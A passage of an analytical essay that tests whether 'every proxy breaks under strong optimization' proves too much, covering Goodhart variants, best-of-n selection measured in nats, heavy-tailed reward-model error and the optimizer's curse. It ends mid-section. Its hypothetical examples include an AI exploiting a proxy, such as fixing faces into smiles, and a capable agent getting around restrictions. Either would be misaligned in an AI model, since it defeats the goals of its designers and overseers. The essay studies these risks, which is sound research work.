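# Does "every proxy breaks under strong optimization" prove too much?

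## What does the objection say, and what would it mean for it to prove too much?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of their true goal. Schools want pupils to learn, and pursue test scores. Central banks want low inflation, and in the 1970s many pursued targets for the money supply. Developers of AI models want helpful and accurate answers, but checking answers by hand is slow and costly, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then optimize for its score.

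Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, often cite it. Some go further and argue that every proxy breaks under strong optimization, so any proposal that optimizes a proxy will fail. This universal objection requires no other knowledge of the proposal. But people, firms and current AI models all pursue proxies too, and most of them do so without catastrophe.

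### From "will tend to collapse" to "every proxy breaks"

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. He describes its origin in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to influence inflation by steering some other quantity. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one way of counting the money in an economy) whose relationship with nominal incomes had so far looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 might explain some of that, but the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

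Goodhart made this point at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, when he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. Goodhart's entry calls the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" and says it rested on limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version states a rule where Goodhart described a tendency. It also covers measures in general rather than a regularity between two quantities, and Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks the law lost a lot through that second change. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the reading stays as good as it was. People trying to eradicate smallpox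 can target the number of infections without making that number misleading. On Davies's account, Goodhart's problem arose because policymakers targeted a quantity that was only correlated with what they cared about. Davies advises targeting the thing itself, which is sound when someone can measure it, but alignment researchers mostly can't.

People writing about AI state the law even more strongly. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas recalls first learning it as the idea that optimizing any imperfectly correlated proxy hard enough won't achieve the goal, and encountering mathematical objections only much later. Some people in machine learning go further and claim that optimizing a proxy effectively enough leaves the goal worse off than if nobody had tried. An economist's aside about monetary statistics has thus become a prediction about every target and every optimizer. That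 prediction could still be right, but Goodhart's evidence is too narrow to support it, so it needs its own argument.

### How critics use it

The best-known attempt at such an argument is *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. Suppose designers give a powerful AI a utility function U (a rule that scores outcomes) as a stand-in for their true values V. U may well be right on average, but the AI looks for the highest U it can find, and outcomes where U overstates V are unusually common among the highest scores. A more powerful AI searches more options, so it finds smaller flaws in U.

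The article then applies the same reasoning to the obvious repairs, each of which needs a definition that is itself another proxy. If the AI is to treat U as only an estimate of V, the designers have to define what counts as an estimate of V, and the search would find the faults in that definition. If the AI is to be cautious wherever it is uncertain, it becomes vulnerable to faults in its measure of uncertainty. Even "mild optimization", a design that deliberately limits optimization, might contain a loophole in its definition of "mild".

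Suppose a reviewer applies this reasoning to a lab's proposal to train a model on human ratings. The lab could explain how accurate the raters are, how far the training will move the model from its starting behaviour, and who would notice if ratings stopped tracking quality. None of this would change the reviewer's verdict, because ratings are a proxy and the universal objection holds that strong optimization breaks every proxy. The reviewer would reject the next proposal for the same reason, whether it relied on a written set of principles or on a debate between two models in front of a judge. The Arbital article is more careful and concedes that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way".

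In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the claim about proxies more cautiously. Großmann argues that three training methods all optimize imperfect proxies from finite evidence: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward model; direct preference optimization, which learns directly from people's choices between answers; and Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to generate the feedback. Großmann concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Saying that there is no general guarantee is a much weaker claim than saying that these methods will fail.

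### The form of the charge

An argument proves too much when the same premises hold in another case where the conclusion is plainly false. The classic example is the monk Gaunilo's reply to the medieval theologian Anselm. Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and so must exist, since existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo replaced God with a perfect island. The same reasoning would prove that the island exists, but it doesn't, so Gaunilo showed that the argument was flawed without having to identify the flaw.

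Laid out in the same way, the universal objection is this:

1. The proposal optimizes a proxy that differs from the true goal.
2. Every such proxy breaks under strong optimization.
3. So the proposal will fail.

The premise that every proxy breaks under strong optimization applies to companies that pursue profit and students who pursue grades as well as to the proposal, because profit and grades are also proxies. Yet companies mostly produce usable goods, and students mostly learn something. The researcher Katja Grace has made this point about corporations.

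The philosopher Moti Mizrahi points out in *On Proving Too Much* that people who say an argument proves too much may mean that a premise is false, that the premises give the conclusion only inconclusive support, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from them at all. All three criticisms have some force here. "Every proxy breaks" may be false. It may be true of many proxies, which would be a reason to worry about a particular one but wouldn't settle whether it breaks. And whatever the facts about proxies, the argument as it stands is invalid, because its premise concerns *strong* optimization and no step establishes that the proposal will optimize strongly.

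The essay *the worst argument in politics* lists the usual replies to the charge that an argument proves too much. A defender of the objection can accept the unwelcome conclusion, or add the steps that explain why the argument holds in one case and not in the other. Those steps can either identify a difference between the cases or supply a missing premise, which makes three possible replies.

A defender can accept the conclusion for companies and students as well. This poses no difficulty for Großmann's version, since nobody can guarantee that a company will serve its purpose under all conditions either, and few people would claim otherwise. Accepting the full-strength version is much harder, because the defender has to explain why the failure of nearly every human institution has gone unnoticed.

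The more common response is to name a relevant difference. Arbital's article already includes one in its comparison with rocketry, where enormous pressures break things that hold up in ordinary engineering. A company searches a small space of strategies slowly, while courts, customers and rivals watch. A very capable AI might search a far larger space with nobody able to check it. If that is the difference, though, the argument depends on the amount of optimization and the presence of checks, not merely on the proposal's use of a proxy.

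The third reply is to add the missing premise that this proposal will push its proxy past the point where the proxy breaks. The argument is then valid, and it no longer applies to most companies, because the premise is false for them. It is also no longer universal, since someone has to find out where the breaking point lies for the particular proposal and how hard the system will push. Most good statements of a relevant difference become a premise like this when spelled out.

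### What counts as breaking

"Breaks" can mean anything from a number becoming useless to the world ending, and much of the dispute comes from people switching between these meanings. G(s) denotes the average level of the true goal when someone optimizes the proxy with strength s, so G(0) is the level with no optimization. We can distinguish four degrees of failure.

1. *Lost tracking.* Among the top scores, a higher proxy score no longer goes with more of the true goal. G(s) levels off.
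2. *Decline.* More optimization of the proxy lowers the true goal: G(s) falls as s rises. The strength at which this starts is the breaking point.
3. *Net loss.* The result is worse than not optimizing at all: G(s) is below G(0).
4. *Catastrophe.* The result is a disaster on a scale that swamps whatever the optimization was for, with human extinction as the limiting case.

Suppose a school drills its pupils for a reading test. With lost tracking, the best scores no longer identify the best readers, though everyone reads better than before. With decline, another month of drilling leaves the pupils reading worse than they did a month earlier. With net loss, they read worse than if the school had never drilled them for the test. Catastrophe isn't really possible here, because a school drilling for a reading test doesn't control enough of the world to cause one. The risk of catastrophe depends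 on the optimizer's reach as much as on the proxy's quality.

Each degree of breaking involves the milder ones at some point, but doesn't by itself lead to the next. Goodhart's 1975 remark was about lost tracking. A statistical relationship stopped holding, but nothing in the remark implies that inflation ended up worse than it would have been without targets. Strathern's sentence is also about a measure ceasing to be good. Engineers usually look for decline. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats over-optimization as operationally visible when the proxy score rises from one step to the next while independently assessed performance falls.

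Wahi's simplest example of an imperfect proxy that never reaches any of the four is one that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the outputs are still ranked correctly, so the highest-scoring output is the best one however strong the selection. Whether an inaccurate proxy is dangerous depends on whether its errors favour bad outcomes over good ones.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value the designer has before deploying any AI. The second is the value that results when a very capable agent maximizes an essentially arbitrary goal, which is far lower in the settings the paper considers. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. Catastrophe is therefore a severe kind of net loss, though the definition leaves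 the exact threshold to the reader.

### How strong is "strong"?

Optimization strength is how far a process shifts outcomes towards high proxy scores, compared with what would have happened without it. For AI models, we can measure this fairly cleanly, starting from the reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before anyone optimizes it. The reference policy assigns a probability to every possible output.

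The simplest way to optimize is to keep only the outputs in the top fraction q by proxy score. Optimization is mild when q is 10 per cent and strong when q is one in a million. In practice, developers use a similar method called best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. This is roughly the same as picking from the top 1/n.

To compare these methods with each other, and with training, researchers use the KL divergence between the optimized behaviour P and the reference behaviour Q:

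KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which optimization has multiplied the probability of each output x, taken over the outputs that the optimized system produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If optimization means selecting the top fraction q of outputs, each output that survives becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats for the top tenth.

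Best-of-n comes out slightly lower, because the best of ten random draws sometimes falls outside the top tenth. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary outputs that the winner beats. When there are no ties, the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ over u, where a single draw would have density 1. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is

log n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this quantity to track how much optimization a developer has done. When ties are possible, the quantity is an upper bound, and Wahi cites it as one.

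| Number of draws n | Selecting the top 1/n (nats) | Best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 12.82 |

The growth is very slow. Going from a thousand draws to a million adds only about 7 nats, and OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws. Developers who want to go further therefore turn to reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it normally produces high-scoring outputs.

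Measuring optimization in nats has limits. OpenAI's post warns that not all nats are equal, since two methods can move a model the same distance but improve it by different amounts. Wahi makes the corresponding point about harm, that distance alone doesn't rank methods by vulnerability. A system can move far in directions where the scorer stays accurate, or move very little and still concentrate on a fault near its starting point. Companies and people also have no obvious reference policy to measure from, so a statement such as "firms optimize less strongly than a future AI would" remains a plausible judgement that nobody has quantified in nats.

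### One dangerous amount for each goal, or one for all

Given these definitions of strength and failure, "every proxy breaks under strong optimization" has more than one meaning. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) studies its most extreme form, in which breaking means human extinction. The paper calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and takes no position on whether it is true. In the version it studies, virtually any goal specification leads to extinction if an AI pursues it "to the extreme". This is the weak reading: for each goal, some amount of optimization is dangerous, but that amount may be enormous and may differ between goals.

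The uniform reading reverses the order of the two halves and makes a much stronger claim, that a single amount of optimization is dangerous for virtually all goals. Anyone who builds a system above that level is in trouble with almost any goal they give it. This reading follows from the weak one if there is a largest threshold among all the goals and each goal stays dangerous above its own threshold. But knowing the largest threshold doesn't help a designer, who needs to know where trouble starts for the particular goal they have chosen.

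A quantitative reading would relate how good the goal specification is to how much optimization it can take before things go wrong. It might give separate thresholds for decline, net loss and catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude proxy turns harmful at 5 nats of optimization, a decent one at 50 and an excellent one at 5,000. The weak reading is true of all three, but a system that applies 20 nats would make only the crude proxy harmful.

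The same numbers show why the weak reading can be true without any actual danger. The amount of optimization needed to cause harm may be more than anyone can reach in practice. Designers may choose goals that don't call for unlimited optimization. An instruction to shut down now is the trivial case, which the word "virtually" is there to exclude. Or designers may notice mild failures early and keep improving the specification, so that the system never reaches the breaking point. A believer in AI catastrophe and a sceptic could therefore both accept the weak reading and still disagree about the questions that matter for policy.

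Getting from an imperfect goal to extinction also takes more than Goodhart's law. The argument that Kovarik and colleagues present as representative includes three further claims: that a wrong goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources, that disruption on a large enough scale kills people, and that a sufficiently powerful agent will get around any restrictions on its actions. These claims are about the world and about power, so someone could accept that all proxies are imperfect and still deny all three.

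Marklund and colleagues recently proved a result of the weak kind. Under conditions that they state, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. The same paper shows that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. It also notes that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring, have been benign. So a critic who cites even a near-universal theorem still has to address how much optimization is too much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shares the pessimism about ever specifying a goal perfectly and uses it to argue for a principled limit on optimization in general-purpose AI.

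### Which mechanisms could make the claim universal

Why would a proxy and a goal come apart at all? Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the causes into four types:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy, so the result is less good than it looks.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual situations where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
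- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in the system, and the intervention itself cuts the link, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them.
- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Many everyday examples of Goodhart's law are causal or adversarial. Goodhart's own case was largely of this kind, since people and banks change what they do once the authorities adopt a target. But those types require an intervention or another agent, so they don't affect a proxy that nobody tampers with. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection pressure, such as someone setting a threshold and keeping what scores above it. If *every* proxy breaks simply because someone optimizes it hard, one of these two has to be the reason.

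These types of Goodhart's law do not support the objection equally well. Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional type "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure, which is the universality the objection needs. But in their simple model, where the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, the cases above a high threshold still have more of the true goal on average than the rest. Extremal Goodhart can do far more damage, but only if the extremes of the particular proxy are bad, and we can't infer that just from its being a proxy.

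## How much harm comes from measurement error alone?

To see how much damage regressional Goodhart can do, write an option's proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is the option's true value and X is the error in measuring it. Suppose for now that the error is independent of the value, so a bad option is as likely as a good one to get a flattering score. Nobody games the measure, and it works the same way at high scores as at low ones. The only problem is that anyone who picks a high U is partly picking a high X.

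### The winner disappoints, but more selection still helps

Suppose a lab uses a reward model's scores to pick a model's answers by best-of-n. Let the true value V and the error X both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, each then accounts for half of any score, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the two standard deviations differ, the expected true value is the score times Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

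Let κₙ be the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is √2·κₙ. The winner's expected true value is half of that, κₙ/√2.

| Draws n | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect measure (κₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

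On average, the winner's true value falls short of its score, and the gap grows with n. But the true value grows too, and the lab keeps getting 71 per cent of what a perfect measure would have found, because the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the winner of a million draws would be worth 0.49 standard deviations above average. When errors are normal and independent, a bad proxy is inefficient, but it doesn't break under stronger selection.

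The correlation between score and true value can be misleading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, measure it only among the options that pass a cut-off, and prove that in the normal case it shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises. In the example above, it is 0.71 across all answers, 0.25 in the top thousandth and 0.19 in the top millionth. But the average true value rises from 2.38 in the top thousandth to 3.50 in the top millionth. The top answers' scores are so close together that the small differences between them are a poor guide to value, but these answers are still far better than the ones the lab rejected. A correlation that vanishes among top performers is therefore weak evidence that a proxy has broken, and doesn't even establish lost tracking.

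### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when an analyst picks the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In a textbook example quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, all the options are worth the same. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of the error when there are three options, and about 2 when there are thirty.

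The optimizer's curse inflates the forecast, but the choice may still be the right one. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, even though a naive estimate of the payoff is too high.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain and combining it with a prior, which is a view of what values are typical before anyone measures the option. This lowers high estimates, and lowers noisier ones more. In the lab's case, it halves every score. The winner of a thousand draws scores 4.58, so the lab expects a true value of 2.29, which is what it gets on average. The same answer still wins, because halving every score doesn't change their order.

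The discount changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins. Someone who doesn't know this can still tell that the 60 is suspicious, because the nine labels average 48.6 and vary about as much as the dice alone would make them. A sensible discount cuts the 60 to about 49, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice.

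Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final instruction's score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate check with 16 questions, reducing the winners' measured advantage by an amount estimated from the loop's own data cut the average error in that advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6. Hu and Tang also tried more careful acceptance rules, but these did not reliably produce better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher.

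The discount also depends on how accurate the prior is. Meta has to estimate the effects of the winners among its many online experiments, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. Arbital's argument against repairs applies here too, since a wide enough search could find the flaws in the prior. That concern is fair, but it assumes that the flaws favour bad options, which the normal model gives no reason to expect.

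### Heavier tails can undo the gains

If errors are normally distributed, one more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Many real measurements produce large errors more often than that. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of an online experiment that compares two versions of a product. A measured improvement of 2 per cent may be convincing, but an improvement of 50 per cent probably means that someone set up the experiment wrongly. Sampling noise is close to normal, but implementation mistakes add errors with a heavier tail than the real effects have, so past some point a higher measured improvement lowers the expected real improvement.

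El-Mhamdi and Hoang begin with a milder case. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which each additional unit of error is rarer by the same factor. Once the cut-off is above 1, every option needs some error to pass. Raising the cut-off further makes passing harder by the same factor for good and bad options, so the mix of survivors stays the same. If the average error is 0.1, the survivors' average true value climbs from 0.5 to 0.90 as selection narrows to the top tenth, and stays at 0.90 however much narrower the selection gets. This is a case of lost tracking, because further selection adds no gains but doesn't reverse the earlier ones.

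With power-law error, the gains also disappear as the cut-off rises. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^−2.5, so doubling x makes such an error only 5.7 times rarer. To reach a cut-off of 2, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 1 and an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 2, so the better option is 5.7 times as likely to pass. To reach a cut-off of 100, they need errors of at least 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely, so the better option has almost no advantage. The average true value of the selected options is 0.64 at a cut-off of 2, 0.52 at 10 and 0.502 at 100, approaching the 0.5 expected from a random pick. If errors are usually small, moderate selection first raises the average close to 1, so the later decline is steep.

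Among options that pass the cut-off, score and value can be negatively correlated. Less valuable options need larger errors to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further a power-law error tends to exceed it. At a cut-off of 10, passing options worth 1 have an average score of 16.0, while those worth 0 average 16.7.

From cases like this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The smallest fraction the rule supports is about the top 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. Few real proxies come close to that, so if the rule held generally, it would strongly support the universal objection.

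But the rule doesn't hold generally. In the normal example the correlation is 0.71, for which the formula gives 100 per cent. That would leave no room for any selection, yet the best of a million draws is far better than the best of ten. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves find another exception when the goal also follows a power law, but with a lighter tail than the error. The harm then starts much later. In the example they plot, the rule would put the limit at about the top 1 in 256, but the decline begins at around 1 in 4 million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scores approaches 1, and the proxy gets better as selection gets stronger.

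*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers all these cases for goals that have a maximum. With independent normal error, best-of-n approaches the maximum as n grows. With errors that fall off exponentially, it reaches a plateau, and with heavier tails it returns to the average of a random pick. The strength of the correlation affects how much selection it takes to reach these outcomes, but not which one occurs.

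This gives a defender of the universal objection a good argument. An evaluator whose errors are nearly always normal might still have a tiny chance of a gross mistake, like the misconfigured experiment. If those rare mistakes have a heavy tail, they eventually determine which answers are selected, and no amount of testing at weaker selection would reveal this, because best-of-n mostly depends on the top 1/n of scores. But in one simulation by Gui and colleagues, true value was still rising at 512 draws, even though the error had a mildly heavy tail that must eventually wipe out all the gains. They also examined public collections of 32 answers per prompt, scored by real reward models. Failures among the top scores were rare, and all of them were in code generation. Collections of that size can't show what would happen with thousands of draws, but they do show that not every reward model has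 heavy-tailed failures at ordinary selection strengths.

### Is it a catastrophe to end up where you started?

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a more general version of the power-law result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. Their theorem has two conditions besides independence. The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it. And the true value must have a lighter tail than the error by more than a linear factor: as t grows, the chance of a value above t has to shrink relative to the chance of an error above t, and faster than 1/t. Then

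E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

As t grows, the average true value of options that score at least t returns to the average over all options. A very high score needs either a huge value or a huge error, and huge errors are so much more common that they explain nearly all very high scores. With normal distributions, a high score most likely comes from a fairly large value combined with a fairly large error.

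Conversely, Thomas and Kwa prove that if the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as selection gets stronger. They don't know whether the quality of something like an AI-written research plan has a light or a heavy tail, so they advise making the evaluator's errors light-tailed to be safe.

They call the return to average "catastrophic Goodhart", and readers objected to the name. One pointed out that doing no better than without optimization isn't very bad, and imagined a lab welcoming the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. The authors replied that they chose the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network trained on a new task loses its skill at an old one. They also questioned whether the average without optimization is safe. Alignment training that leaves a model no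 better aligned than before is a bad outcome for the company, and a random choice from everything a superintelligent system could do might be a disaster.

The readers are right about the word. The theorem describes a decline to G(0), the level with no optimization, plus the loss of any resources the optimization used. If G(0) is disastrous, the danger existed before anyone used the proxy, and using the proxy didn't remove it. That matters a great deal to someone relying on the proxy for safety, but the optimization didn't cause the disaster. The published version, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), extends the worry to training with a KL penalty, which doesn't guarantee good outcomes when errors are heavy-tailed.

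Independent error can't push the average below G(0). If the error is fixed at any value x, an option passes the cut-off t exactly when V is at least t − x. Throwing out the lowest values can't lower the average of V. This is true for every x, so it is also true when we average over x. The same is true of best-of-n, because it amounts to a mixture of such cut-offs.

The guarantee compares selection with a random pick from the same options, but sometimes the relevant alternative is to make no change. Hu and Tang analyse a loop in which every proposed change is equally harmful. If each one lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error, a single proposal has a 16 per cent chance of looking like an improvement. With four proposals and independent errors, the chance that at least one does is 50 per cent. A loop that adopts whatever looks better will keep getting worse, even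 though each change it adopts was measured as a gain. It never does worse than adopting proposals at random, but it does worse than leaving things alone.

Most rewrites after the first were harmful in Hu and Tang's experiments. Their exploratory runs showed steady deterioration, but their larger, preregistered study did not. A designer who knows that most changes are harmful can also require a larger measured gain before adopting one.

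### When bad options get the biggest errors

The independence assumption is a convenience, and Thomas and Kwa say that real cases will violate it. More ambitious plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. Some very good plans might be easier to evaluate, such as a formal proof that a computer can check. Thomas and Kwa still defend independence as a rough model, arguing that what makes a plan persuasive often has little to do with what makes it good. For example, sophisticated wording can raise a plan's rating without changing its quality much.

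A small change to this assumption can matter a lot. In an example from a comment on their post, V is standard normal, and the score includes normal error with a variance of 4 only when V is between −1 and 1. Options outside that range get perfectly accurate scores. If every option had the same noise, the average true value would grow without limit as the cut-off rose. Removing the noise from the best options makes the result worse, because nearly all very high scores now come from mediocre options with large positive errors. The average true value is 0.74 at a cut-off of 1 and only 0.32 at a cut-off of 4. At still higher cut-offs it slowly climbs back towards 1, the top of the noisy range, although the comment suggests that it goes to zero.

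In this example, picking the highest estimate never does worse than picking at random, but in Arbital's version of the optimizer's curse it does. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Picking at random gives −$5 on average. Picking the highest estimate selects one of the bad actions about nine times in ten and gives roughly −$17 on average, even though every estimate is unbiased and every error is normally distributed.

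Gui and colleagues prove that when error is normal and its spread depends on the true value, best-of-n converges on whichever true value has the noisiest scores. A wider spread makes a high score s more likely by an amount that depends on s², while a higher true value helps only in proportion to s, so the spread matters more once scores are high enough. If the true value with the noisiest scores is below average, strong selection does worse than choosing at random. Ordinary accuracy tests might miss this. In one simulation where true value fell as selection increased, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

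The harm has no limit when true values have no lower limit. In an exercise Thomas and Kwa set for their readers, good options get accurate scores. An option with a negative value v scores v² half the time, and otherwise scores low enough that the error averages zero at every true value. An option worth −5 therefore has an even chance of scoring 25, and options that bad are vastly more common than options truly worth 25. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the options that pass it falls without limit.

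El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach the same conclusion with an example where the problem is harder to detect. The error has the same mean and variance at every true value, and only its tail changes, getting heavier as the true value falls. An auditor who checked the mean and variance at each true value would find nothing wrong, yet strong enough selection makes the outcome arbitrarily bad.

Dependence between the goal and the error doesn't always do damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drop the independence assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. This doesn't contradict Arbital's example, where all the errors are normal, because Majka and El-Mhamdi's light-tailed case makes the goal and the error jointly normal, which forces the error to have the same spread at every true value. The average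 error can still rise or fall with the true value, but bad options can't be noisier than good ones. They also give an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, where over-optimization occurs at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the error's tail is.

### How far measurement error gets the objection

The winner's disappointment is the only effect here that is close to universal, and it isn't one of the four degrees of failure. It makes the proxy score a poor forecast, but the true goal can keep improving the whole time.

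Independent error can cause lost tracking if its tail is exponential and the goal has a maximum, and it can cause decline if its tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's. It can't cause a net loss compared with picking at random, but it can cause one compared with leaving things alone if most of the available changes are harmful. A net loss compared with picking at random requires errors that favour bad options, and a catastrophe also requires that some of the options be catastrophic. So a critic who predicts either outcome for a particular proposal needs evidence about where the proposal's evaluator makes its largest errors. Usually that means identifying a kind of situation in which the evaluator stops working, and the explanation then has more to do with extremal Goodhart than with noise.

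## Why can a proxy that works in ordinary cases fail at the extremes?

Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make people happy and tells it to maximize smiles. In ordinary life, people who smile are usually happier than people who don't, so the proxy passes any check the designer is likely to run. A system that can only choose which jokes to show people will probably increase both smiles and happiness. A system that sets rules for shops could get more smiles by requiring staff to grin all day, which won't make them happier. A system that controls medicine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. One that controls factories might make models of smiling faces, because they are easier to produce than smiling people.

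The system may count every smile correctly and still fail, because it has moved into situations where smiles no longer indicate happiness. This is called extremal Goodhart. The designer checks the proxy on ordinary cases, but optimization then favours unusual cases because they score higher. Nobody has checked the proxy on those cases, and its link with the goal may be weaker, absent or reversed.

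*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values inside the range of the data, and extrapolation, which estimates values outside it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the system's behaviour can change sharply as it scales up.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a proxy can fail at the extremes. One is that the proxy relies on a simplified model that is accurate only in the range where people collected data. Suppose the benefit of a dose x of some medicine is x − 0.1x², and a trial tests doses between 0 and 1. The straight line 0.9x fits the results to within 0.025. But the true benefit peaks at a dose of 5 and falls to zero at 10, where the line predicts a benefit of 9. At a dose of 20, the line predicts 18 and the true benefit is −20.

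The other reason is that the relationship itself changes past some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the same reading can go with much more damage than before. The two authors also note that the types of Goodhart's law often occur together. Fixing people's faces in a smile is also causal Goodhart, because the intervention itself breaks the link between smiles and happiness.

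*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful. A critic therefore still needs a reason to expect high scores to come with bad outcomes.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

One reason is limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. As the robot keeps raising the attributes in its proxy, it eventually uses up resources that the other attributes need.

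Suppose a town divides $2 million between clinics and schools. Let x be the spending on clinics and y the spending on schools, in millions, so x + y = 2. The true value is ln x + ln y, so doubling either budget always adds the same amount. The town's AI system measures only clinics, so it maximizes ln x, starting from x = 0.5. The last column shows what happens if the true value is √x + √y instead.

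| Clinics x | Schools y | Proxy ln x | True value ln x + ln y | True value √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.69 | −0.29 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.29 | 1.93 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −1.66 | 1.69 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.92 | 1.51 |
| approaching 2 | approaching 0 | approaching 0.69 | falls without limit | approaching 1.41 |

At first the proxy works well because clinics are short of money. An extra million there is worth 1/x = 2 at the margin, compared with 1/y = 0.67 for schools. The two are equal at x = 1, and moving more money to clinics after that does more harm than good. Past x = 1.5 the town is worse off than when it started. By x = 1.9, each extra dollar for clinics does about a nineteenth of the good it would do in schools, but the system keeps moving money because the proxy is still rising.

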